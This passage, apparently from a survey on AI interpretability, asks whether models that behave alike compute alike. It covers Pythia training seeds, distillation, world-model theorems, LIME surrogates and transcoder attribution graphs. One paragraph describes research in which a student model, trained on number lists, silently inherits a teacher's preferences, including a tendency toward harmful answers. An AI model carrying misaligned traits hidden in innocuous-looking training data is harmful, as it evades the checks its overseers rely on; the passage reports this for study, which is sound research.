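He and colleagues designed the pair to match, so they also checked whether ordinary training produces networks that behave alike but work differently. They examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The task was to complete sentences that name two people and then name one of them again as the giver of something, such as a drink. The right answer is the other person, whose name has appeared only once.

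The researchers looked for the *attention heads* that carry the answer. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and this model has 144 of them. The researchers used an *interchange intervention*, which replaces an internal value with the one the network computes on a different input. They replaced the outputs of some heads with those from a second sentence, in which the other name was repeated, and checked whether the model switched to the second sentence's answer. A set of heads counted as sufficient if the model switched on more than 90% of sentence pairs.

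All ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate. One head was sufficient in two of them, four needed exactly two heads, and the other four needed at least three. These counts depend on the 90% threshold, but the underlying differences are large. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of pairs in one model and 23.6% in another. The mechanism also changed within the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, where the best single head's success rate fell from 93% to 29% while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

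These runs show that a similar score on the same test, which is the evidence people normally have, reveals little about the circuit. They do not show that trained networks can be exact clones with different circuits, since two models with 95% accuracy may fail on different sentences. Sun and Toneva (2026) made the same point in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, using mechanisms they knew in advance. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by looking for duplicates, and turned each into 100 networks. All 600 networks scored at least 96%. A comparison of internal activations clearly separated the two families, with an average similarity of 0.43 between sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding.

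Claims about mechanism are still practical to establish for models of moderate size. He and colleagues registered claims about sufficient sets of heads in seven models of up to 7.6 billion weights, predicted how many interventions each claim would need, and then tested 223 of them. They certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and the number fell within the predicted range about nine times in ten. The usual shortcut, estimating a success rate from 100 prompts and judging the claim by that estimate, was much less reliable. In six models of the GPT-2 type, it gave the wrong answer 38% of the time when a claim was false by half a percentage point.

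### Copies trained on outputs

Developers make behavioural clones through distillation, which trains a student network on a teacher network's outputs. For a given photograph, the teacher might assign 90% to "cat", 9% to "dog" and 1% to "truck", and the training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its percentages closer to these. Student language models are often trained only on text the teacher has written. In both cases, the measure of error compares only outputs, so it does not penalise a student for computing the teacher's answer in a different way.

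In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. A single picture shows such a network's output for every pixel, and each neuron's activations can also be shown as a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. The researchers then took a second network with the same architecture but random starting weights, and trained it on the first network's outputs until its skull looked identical.

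Inside the first network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The second network shows no symmetry until its final layer. When the researchers varied single weights in the first network, the mouth opened or one eye winked. Doing the same in the second network smeared the image into meaningless shapes. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do work that one piece could do, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones.

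When Kumar and colleagues changed the second network's weights in random directions, its skull image lost its shape. This test does not depend on the choice of coordinates, so it answers the objection that the network might be just as orderly if its activations were described in different ones. The larger claim that language models are fractured in the same way remains a hypothesis. The detailed comparisons cover only three tiny networks that people had selected over many generations. But they show why a mechanism can matter even when the outputs are already perfect, because editing the two skull networks or training them further will give very different results.

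Training one model on another's outputs can also pass on traits that the outputs don't appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything other than numbers and trained a student model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. When the teacher instead tended to give harmful answers, the student learned that tendency from the numbers as well.

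The student's tendency to pick up the teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers largely disappeared when the two came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If both start from the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, one small training step on the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, cannot move the student away from the teacher and will generally move it closer. The numbers alone therefore did not determine whether a student came to prefer owls, since students with different starting weights learned different things from them. Someone comparing teacher and student only on lists of numbers would have missed the preference in both.

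The theorem also suggests that matching outputs are somewhat better evidence of a shared mechanism when the networks started from the same weights. The skull networks and the ten Pythia models all started from different weights.

### What rich behaviour can reveal

A network that draws one skull does very little, and it is fair to object that a system with a wide range of abilities has less freedom in how it works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind. Their environment has finitely many states, and *P* is the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. The agent receives a goal made of up to *n* subgoals and chooses actions. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then calculate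 an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. A researcher asks a robot to press the button ten times, and the goal is met if the door opens at most *r* times or if it opens more than *r* times. The robot's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. When *r* is 6, a perfect robot pursues "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. When *r* is 7, it switches to "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. The switch at 7 implies that the probability of the door opening on each press is between 7/11 and 8/11, or about 0.64 and 0.73. Goals with more presses narrow this range.

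The result requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered accurate models even from agents that failed some goals completely, as long as the average failure rate was low. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole environment.

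The theorem narrows what a competent agent can be like, because the agent's choices must carry accurate information about the world. But the world model is calculated from those choices alone, so two agents that always choose alike yield the same model, however different they are inside. A lookup table of a competent agent's choices would also "contain" a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses the model, for example to plan. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for *n* states and *m* actions holds *n* log *m* bits of information about its world (about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions), but makes no claim about the form that information takes.

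Some facts about the world model also remain unknown. The recovered probabilities match those of the real environment, within the error bound, but may differ from those in any model the agent uses. To recover the agent's own model, Richens and colleagues have to assume that the agent has one and acts almost consistently with it. The recovered probabilities can also misrepresent rare events, because the relative error may be very large when *P* is small. If two features of the environment change at the same time, the probabilities generally do not show which one causes the other.

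Real agents may not meet the theorem's conditions either. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, show that any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will exceed any fixed failure rate once goals are long enough. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers goals up to a stated length, but it limits how far the theorem can be applied. Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's model one transition at a time, and prove that a model reconstructed from behaviour outside the certified transitions must be wrong somewhere.

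Causal gaps can have practical consequences. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for ordinary patients. They write down two internal models that agree on everything observable in those patients, including blood pressure. The models disagree about patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the better level. Working through the equations gives these chances of a good outcome:

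| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would give the new patients treatment 1, and an AI with the second would give them treatment 0. An evaluator could not tell which the AI will do from its decisions about ordinary patients, but could find out by presenting it with simulated patients on the second drug. Checking more pixels would not reveal the difference between the two skull networks. Telling them apart requires looking at their neurons or changing their weights.

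Inferring an agent's mechanism from its behaviour is even harder when its goal is unknown. Richens and colleagues give the agent its goals and infer its world model from its choices. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from the choices and a known world model. An observer who has only the choices must infer both at once, and many combinations of goal and world model can fit. It may even be possible to assign a goal and beliefs to an agent that acts entirely at random.

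## Simplified surrogates: useful idealisation or error

A perfect behavioural clone can be as hard to understand as the network it copies. A surrogate model is simpler but reproduces the network's behaviour less exactly, and people use surrogates to explain why a network refused a loan or flagged an X-ray. Scientists in other fields also explain things with models they know to be false, and philosophers have tried to work out when this is justified.

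### A false gas law

The ideal gas law connects the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* moles of gas:

*PV* = *nRT*

The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they took up no space and exerted no forces on each other. Real particles do both, and the van der Waals equation corrects for this. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures within half a percent of each other. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40.

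A deliberate falsehood of this kind is an *idealisation*, and some idealisations fail. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and later versions dropped the limit.

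According to Michael Strevens, an idealisation may misstate only factors that make no difference to the result. At low pressure and high temperature, the forces between particles hardly affect the pressure, and setting them to zero makes that obvious. Physicists can check this by putting the forces back as a series of correction terms, which become vanishingly small. The 5-kilometre limit fails Strevens's standard because it changed the comparison between roads and farms.

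Catherine Elgin is more permissive and asks only that a model be "true enough" for its purpose, a view that Páez shares in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan explains Angela Potochnik's view that the falsehood itself can help. Because so many causes overlap, scientists may have to leave out some real ones to see the pattern that interests them. One model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how bats evolve, but leaving them out makes it easier to see how sharing benefits bats in the long run.

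Strevens would let a surrogate misrepresent only factors that have no effect on the network's output. Potochnik would also let it misrepresent factors that do have an effect, if this reveals a pattern the user cares about.

### A straight line for a curve

The best-known method of making surrogates for single decisions is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works on any classifier and needs no access to the inside. Suppose a classifier decides that a message comes from a discussion group about atheism. The LIME program then:

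1. makes many variations of the message by deleting words at random;
2. runs the classifier on each variation;
3. gives more weight to the variations that are closer to the original;
4. fits a linear model, which adds up one number for each word present and may use at most *K* words.

In general, the explanation of the target *f*'s output for an input *x* is

ξ(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) + Ω(*g*)

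*G* is a family of simple models, *L* measures how badly *g* fits *f* near *x*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues use

*L* = Σ π*ₓ*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]², where π*ₓ*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²)

The sum runs over the variations *z*, and *z*′ lists which words each one contains. *D* is the distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall as the distance grows. The penalty Ω is infinite for any model that uses more than *K* words and zero otherwise.

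Ribeiro and colleagues used a linear surrogate with about ten words to explain a classifier that sorted messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one message, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The surrogate correctly pointed to a serious fault in the classifier, even though the classifier itself was not a linear model of so few words.

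A network with one input shows what such a surrogate gets right and wrong. Suppose the network outputs the square of its input, *f*(*x*) = *x*², and someone fits a straight line to it near *x* = 1. As the weights concentrate on inputs closer to 1, the best line approaches 2*x* − 1. The error of this line is

*x*² − (2*x* − 1) = (*x* − 1)²

At *x* = 1.1 the line gives 1.2 and the network 1.21. At *x* = 3 the line gives 5 and the network 9. The line correctly shows that a small increase in *x* near 1 raises the network's output by about twice as much. Near *x* = −1, however, a small increase lowers the network's output.

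Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished fidelity near one input from fidelity everywhere, and warned that if the target is highly nonlinear even near the chosen input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The choice of readable features can also rule out a faithful explanation. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of important patches will explain why. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate matches the target on variations of the input and reporting the result to the user.

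### Whether explanations must be wrong

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected to surrogate explanations altogether. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin wrote, because an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Since users don't know which 10%, Rudin concluded that they cannot trust the explanation or the model it explains.

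Rudin considered it a more important problem that even a surrogate with nearly perfect outputs may rely on different features from the original. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in the linear model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race in the same way. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Since age and criminal history are correlated with race, a linear model can use race to compensate for nonlinear effects of age and criminal history that it cannot fit, even if COMPAS never uses race. ProPublica therefore made a map-territory error, whether or not COMPAS depends on race as it claimed.

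The argument that explanations must be wrong is weaker than the argument about features. A simple explanation can match every output without being the same model, as the add-and-subtract rule does for the clock-face network. The 90% argument depends on whether anyone can tell where the errors are, which is easy for the line 2*x* − 1, because its error grows with distance from 1, but usually hard for a real network.

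Rudin recommended calling such surrogates "summary statistics" or "trends", and using readable models from the start where the stakes are high. A three-rule model based only on age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin's advice is good for courts, but it does not help anyone who has to understand a network already in use.

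The philosopher Will Fleisher, whose argument Sullivan examines, replies that surrogates can give understanding in the same way as the ideal gas law, which also misdescribes how its target works and gets some results wrong. Fleisher finds three benefits of idealisation in LIME. Its linear models are simple enough to follow. They give most features a weight of zero, which marks those features as unimportant to the decision. They also focus on one pattern of interest, such as how small changes in an applicant's debt would affect a loan decision.

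The ideal gas law shows that a false explanation can give understanding, but it does not follow that any particular LIME explanation does. Physicists know at what pressures the gas law fails and can calculate the size of what it leaves out. Someone given a LIME list of important words usually does not know when the explanation fails or how much it omits.

### Sullivan's criteria

Sullivan's *SIDEs* is an attempt to supply the missing standards. The name stands for separating idealisations from deceptive explanations, and the framework asks a series of questions about an explanation:

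1. **Purpose.** Is the explanation meant to show why a bank's network refused a loan, or how the applicant could get a different answer? If gender was the main reason, the second sort of explanation will leave it out, because the applicant cannot act on it.
2. **Practice.** Does the explanation use a recognised kind of idealisation that suits this purpose? Sullivan mostly tests surrogates against Strevens's kind.
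3. **Ideals and rules.** Which values govern that kind of idealisation, and has the surrogate passed a test based on them?
4. **Presentation.** Do the people who receive the explanation know what it is for and what it distorts?

Sullivan offers three possible rules for testing a surrogate *e* of a target *b*. The *map* rule requires the surrogate and target to give the same output for every input, *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*). The *elimination* rule requires the target's decision to stay the same, *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*), when any set *Y* of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant is removed from the full set *X*. The third rule requires only that one of the other two holds with a probability above some threshold.

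The elimination rule has to cover sets of features because one feature can make up for the absence of another. Suppose a network approves anyone who has either savings or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Removing either one doesn't change the decision, but removing both leads to a refusal. A surrogate that called both irrelevant would pass a test that removes one feature at a time but fail Sullivan's rule.

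LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs, do poorly by these rules. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with its target on only about 85% of cases, and LIME often scored lower. In another study, researchers designed classifiers whose most important feature did not show up in LIME or SHAP explanations. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested the elimination rule directly, and concluded that these methods probably distort factors that make a difference.

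Elimination is the most useful of these rules for learning about a network, because applying it means changing the network's inputs and observing the result. The map rule is too strict, because the line 2*x* − 1 fails it everywhere except at *x* = 1, even though the line is informative nearby. The rule is also too weak, because a behavioural clone passes it even if it works in an entirely different way from the network. Any workable rule for surrogates needs a stated range of inputs and a tolerance.

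### Many surrogates for one network

Páez doubts that *toy surrogate models* are idealisations in either of the usual senses. These surrogates, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees, describe a whole model in a form that non-experts can follow. A *Galilean* idealisation is a temporary simplification that scientists hope to remove once they can do the full calculation. But removing all the simplifications from a surrogate would bring back the unreadable original. An *Aristotelian* idealisation, such as Strevens's, keeps only the factors that truly make a difference. Páez argues that a set of such factors would have to be unique, whereas the usual procedures can produce many equally accurate surrogates that use different features.

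The same thing happens with the curve *x*². Near *x* = 1, the formula 1 + 2 ln *x* is also a good surrogate. At *x* = 1.01, the formula and the line 2*x* − 1 are both within 0.0002 of the network's output. At *x* = 3, the formula gives about 3.2, the line gives 5, and the network gives 9.

This example supports a narrower conclusion than Páez's. A good fit does not show which factors make a difference, but there may still be a fact about which ones do. Anyone who can run the network can find out by changing its inputs. If two surrogates differ on whether an input matters in a given range, at most one is right.

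Páez proposes judging toy surrogates as tools. A surrogate should approximate its target reasonably well, and user studies should confirm that people understand it. Researchers often neglect the second condition. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating one popular type of explanation included a user study. A person who understands the target through a surrogate should be able to use the target, manipulate it and work out what it would do in other circumstances. One of Páez's examples is a small decision tree extracted from a complex model for predicting type 2 diabetes. In the tree, lower cholesterol combined with lower tobacco use makes a significant difference to whether the model classes a patient as high-risk, and Páez suggests that patients could use this information to change their habits.

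### The network and the world

The diabetes tree may show a patient how to change the model's prediction, but changing the prediction does not necessarily prevent diabetes. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, make the same distinction for loans. "Why did the system deny me credit" is a question about a program, while "why am I not credit-worthy" is about a person's finances. A surrogate models a network, which often models something else, so a claim based on the surrogate can be wrong because the surrogate misrepresents the network or because the network misrepresents what it models.

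*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) uses the term *link uncertainty* to mean a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which can be run with two kinds of coin on a chequerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board becomes segregated, even though being in a local minority is not enough to make a coin move. The model gives a how-possibly explanation of segregated cities. It could become a how-actually explanation only with evidence that such preferences drive people's moves. Researchers first tested this many years later and found some limited support.

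Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque but have different links to the world. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer. Another, Deep Patient, learned from about 700,000 patients' records and predicts 78 conditions. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because it relied partly on which tests doctors had ordered, and doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. The third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, using many cues from grooming and photographic convention. Its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but its link to that theory is very weak. Sullivan argues that missing evidence limits understanding of the world in these cases more than the networks' opacity does.

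The idea also applies to a surrogate and its network. A surrogate that highlights the word "Posting" is a how-possibly explanation of the classifier's decision until someone removes the word and reruns the classifier. This evidence is much easier to get than evidence about cities, so researchers have less excuse for not having it.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how far apart the two targets can be. The study fits the best linear surrogate *g* to a network *f* and calculates a *linearity score*:

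λ(*f*) = 1 − E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / Var(*f*(*x*))

The numerator is the surrogate's average squared error, and the denominator is the variance of the network's outputs. A score of 1 means a linear model reproduces the network perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always giving the network's average output. A similar score, *R*², measures how well a model predicts the real data.

On a noisy artificial curve, *y* = *x* sin *x*, the network had an *R*² of 0.98 and a linearity score of about zero, as expected. On medical insurance costs, the network had an *R*² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data. The linear surrogate followed the network closely, with a linearity score of 0.92, but its *R*² on the real costs was only 0.67.

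Part of this result follows from algebra. On any one set of data, no line is more accurate than the one fitted to that data, so a line fitted to the network can at best equal it. The surrogate falls short because it copies some of the network's errors. If Eshbaugh had fitted and scored all the models on the same data, the copied errors would account for 0.11 of the network's total shortfall of 0.13. Such a large share would be unusual for a well-trained network, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

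The third experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80% of the income range and tested it on the extremes as well.

| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The surrogate matched the network as closely in the highest group as in the middle one, but in the highest group the network was so inaccurate that the surrogate predicted prices better than it did. The linearity score therefore did not show that the network was failing off-distribution.

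A faithful account of a network should reproduce its mistakes, so these results do not count against a surrogate as such an account. They show, however, that relying on an average is dangerous. In the insurance experiment, the surrogate missed only 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, but that 8% included the non-linear patterns that made the network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh's surrogate would therefore be of little use to someone who wanted to know how the network outperformed the simple model.

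Scientists often train a network on some phenomenon, explain the network, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. They check that the network is reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens, and that the explanation is faithful to the network. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect scores on both checks would not show that the explanation holds for the phenomenon, because neither tests the explanation against how the phenomenon itself works.

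The first case is a set of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Some of them relied partly on the markers that show which side of the body is which, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between images. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The second case is harder to detect. If sick patients were positioned differently from healthy ones in every hospital, a network could rely on the positioning instead of the disease and still pass every test on ordinary data. Exposing the error would require an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and someone would have to know to vary the positioning. In the third case, the network is right about every possible input and uses no misleading feature, but it may still reach its answers by different steps from those in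 nature.

Oh and Jin conclude that an explained network can suggest hypotheses about the world, which then need support from outside the network. Similarly, a surrogate can suggest hypotheses about the network it simplifies, which need support from outside the surrogate. But researchers can test these hypotheses by varying the network's inputs and internal values at will, which is rarely possible when the subject is a disease.

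### A test for map-territory errors

Sullivan discusses a view from the philosopher James Nguyen that suggests how to separate a legitimate distortion from an error. A photograph with inverted colours looks less like its subject than an ordinary one, but a viewer who knows about the inversion can learn just as much from it. A model therefore needs a key for turning facts about the model into claims about the target. Physics students learn such a key along with the ideal gas law.

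For a surrogate, the distortion is legitimate if the claim that someone draws about the network would still be true after restoring the detail that the surrogate leaves out. If the claim is true only of the surrogate, it is a map-territory error. To tell which it is, a researcher can take three steps:

1. Write the claim as a statement about the network, with a range of inputs and a tolerance, so that it answers a declared query.
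2. Ask whether the fitting method would have given the surrogate the relevant feature whatever the network was like. Linear LIME always returns a linear model, so the straightness of the line is no evidence about the network.
3. Test the claim on the network itself, by changing inputs if it is about outputs, and by examining or changing internal values if it is about internal steps.

The line 2*x* − 1 supports both kinds of claim about the network that computes *x*²:

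| Claim about the network | Where it comes from | Check on the network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.9 and 1.1, the output is within 0.01 of 2*x* − 1 | The fit near 1 | The error, (*x* − 1)², is at most 0.01 | Legitimate distortion |
| Near 1, a small increase in *x* raises the output about twice as much | The fitted slope | From 1 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.21 | Legitimate distortion |
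| At *x* = 3 the output is 5 | The straightness of the line | The output is 9 | Map-territory error |
| Increasing *x* always raises the output | The straightness of the line | From −2 to −1, the output falls from 4 to 1 | Map-territory error |
| The network doubles *x* and subtracts 1 | The way the formula is written | The network multiplies *x* by itself | Map-territory error |

The last claim is false even at *x* = 1, where the line and the network give the same output. As with the clock-face network, matching outputs cannot show whether a claim about internal steps is true. This is one reason some researchers fit readable stand-ins, such as transcoders, to parts of a network instead of fitting one surrogate to the whole.

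## Replacement parts and stand-in models

A *transcoder* has to match the output of a single layer, so it has less room to work differently from the original network than a surrogate that only has to match the network's final outputs. Researchers mostly use transcoders on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Besides attention heads, a transformer has MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which use thousands of neurons to process the information at each token. Transcoders imitate these layers using units that researchers hope are easier to interpret than neurons.

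### From transcoders to attribution graphs

To train a transcoder for one MLP layer, a researcher:

1. runs the target network on a large collection of text and records the layer's input *x* and output *y* at each token;
2. sets up a large number of new units, called *features*, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x* and stays at zero unless the sum passes a threshold;
3. multiplies each feature's activation by a set of output weights and adds up the results to get *ŷ*, an attempt at the layer's output;
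4. adjusts all these weights to bring *ŷ* closer to *y* while keeping few features active.

The researcher then labels each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. A feature that activates on mentions of Houston, Austin and the Alamo might get the label "Texas".

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used *cross-layer* transcoders. Their features read the input of one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises

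Σ ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* × ‖*W*ᵢ‖ × *a*ᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and measures the error. The second runs over features and penalises activity. Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, ‖*W*ᵢ‖ is the length of the vector of all its output weights, and λ and *c* are settings. The formula rewards accuracy and sparsity, but no term requires *ŷ* to be computed by the same steps as in the original layer.

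Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoders gives a replacement model. The best one for an 18-layer research model had ten million features and chose the same next token as the original model on about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate, because each transcoder receives the slightly wrong outputs of earlier ones.

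Later replacement models have matched the original more closely, but on narrower material. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a small Qwen model agreed with the original 98.7% of the time on prompts for the task under study. In *DifFRACT* (2026), transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator, and its pictures kept their composition and style but lost fine detail. All these comparisons are of outputs, so they don't show whether the replacement uses the original's mechanism.

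To study a single prompt, researchers build a *local* replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns at the values the original network computed, and wherever a transcoder's output differs from the real layer's, they add the difference back as an *error node*. If the layer outputs 5.0 and the transcoder 4.6, the error node supplies 0.4. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the resulting model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt. This match doesn't show that the transcoders approximate the layers well, because a transcoder that always output zero would match too, with the error node supplying the whole 5.0.

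An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the local replacement model at work. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the strength

*A* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w*ₛₜ is the weight connecting the two on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If a "Texas" feature gets 3 from "Dallas" features, 1 from "state" features and 1 from an error node, then a fifth of its input is unexplained. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the trail stops there.

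The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning program keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the answer. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand into *supernodes*.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both groups activate "say Austin". A direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the graph suggests that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a memorised shortcut.

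Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. One common reason for failure is that the graphs don't explain how attention patterns form. When Haiku correctly answers "(B)" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Error nodes can also hide the important part of the computation. When the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

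The labels are a further source of error. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) argues that features and circuit graphs invite map-territory errors because they carry abstractions from the people who make them. Ameisen and colleagues describe a mistake of roughly this sort. They judged from text examples that one feature represented sums ending in 5. When they plotted its activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, they saw that it responded specifically to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

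### Checks on the original network

Because a graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a set of hypotheses about the original model and test them by intervention. They suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku itself by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value. The "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

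Some of these results were almost bound to agree with the graph. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, and B exciting C. With attention frozen, A's effect on B depends on the same fixed weights that the researchers used to draw the edge, so suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically. Only the effects on C and on the final answer really test the graph. The answer "Sacramento" is therefore much better evidence than the weakening of the "Texas" features.

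The tests are also fairly easy to pass, because researchers usually change whole groups of features at once, often by large amounts, and choose the range of layers where the effect is greatest. In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed every feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects in exactly the right order.

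They also made the same changes to the original model and the local replacement model and compared the results. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew substantially in later layers. The graphs therefore seem fairly reliable for large effects over short distances, but individual links in a long chain need to be tested separately.

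### A feature that the network does not have

A replacement can go wrong even when it reproduces a layer well, and Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. It needs two neurons per number:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For *x* = −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. A transcoder easily learns these two neurons when trained on random lists in which some numbers are zero and the others lie between −1 and 1.

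Olah then made one list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the transcoder's training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on *p* and outputs *p*. With convenient weights, it computes

*m* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2)

and adds *m* to each of the first three outputs. On *p* itself, *m* = 3 − 2 = 1, so the answer is right. The network has no such feature and treats *p* like any other list. The transcoder gains from memorising *p* because the true solution needs three active features on that list and the new one needs only itself. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they no longer activated on *p*. Both repetition and pressure for sparsity are necessary for this to happen, and Olah found that their product determined whether such features formed.

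The two mechanisms respond differently to a small change. If the first number drops to 0.9, the network outputs (0.9, 1, 1). With only the memorising feature active, *m* = 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, and the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

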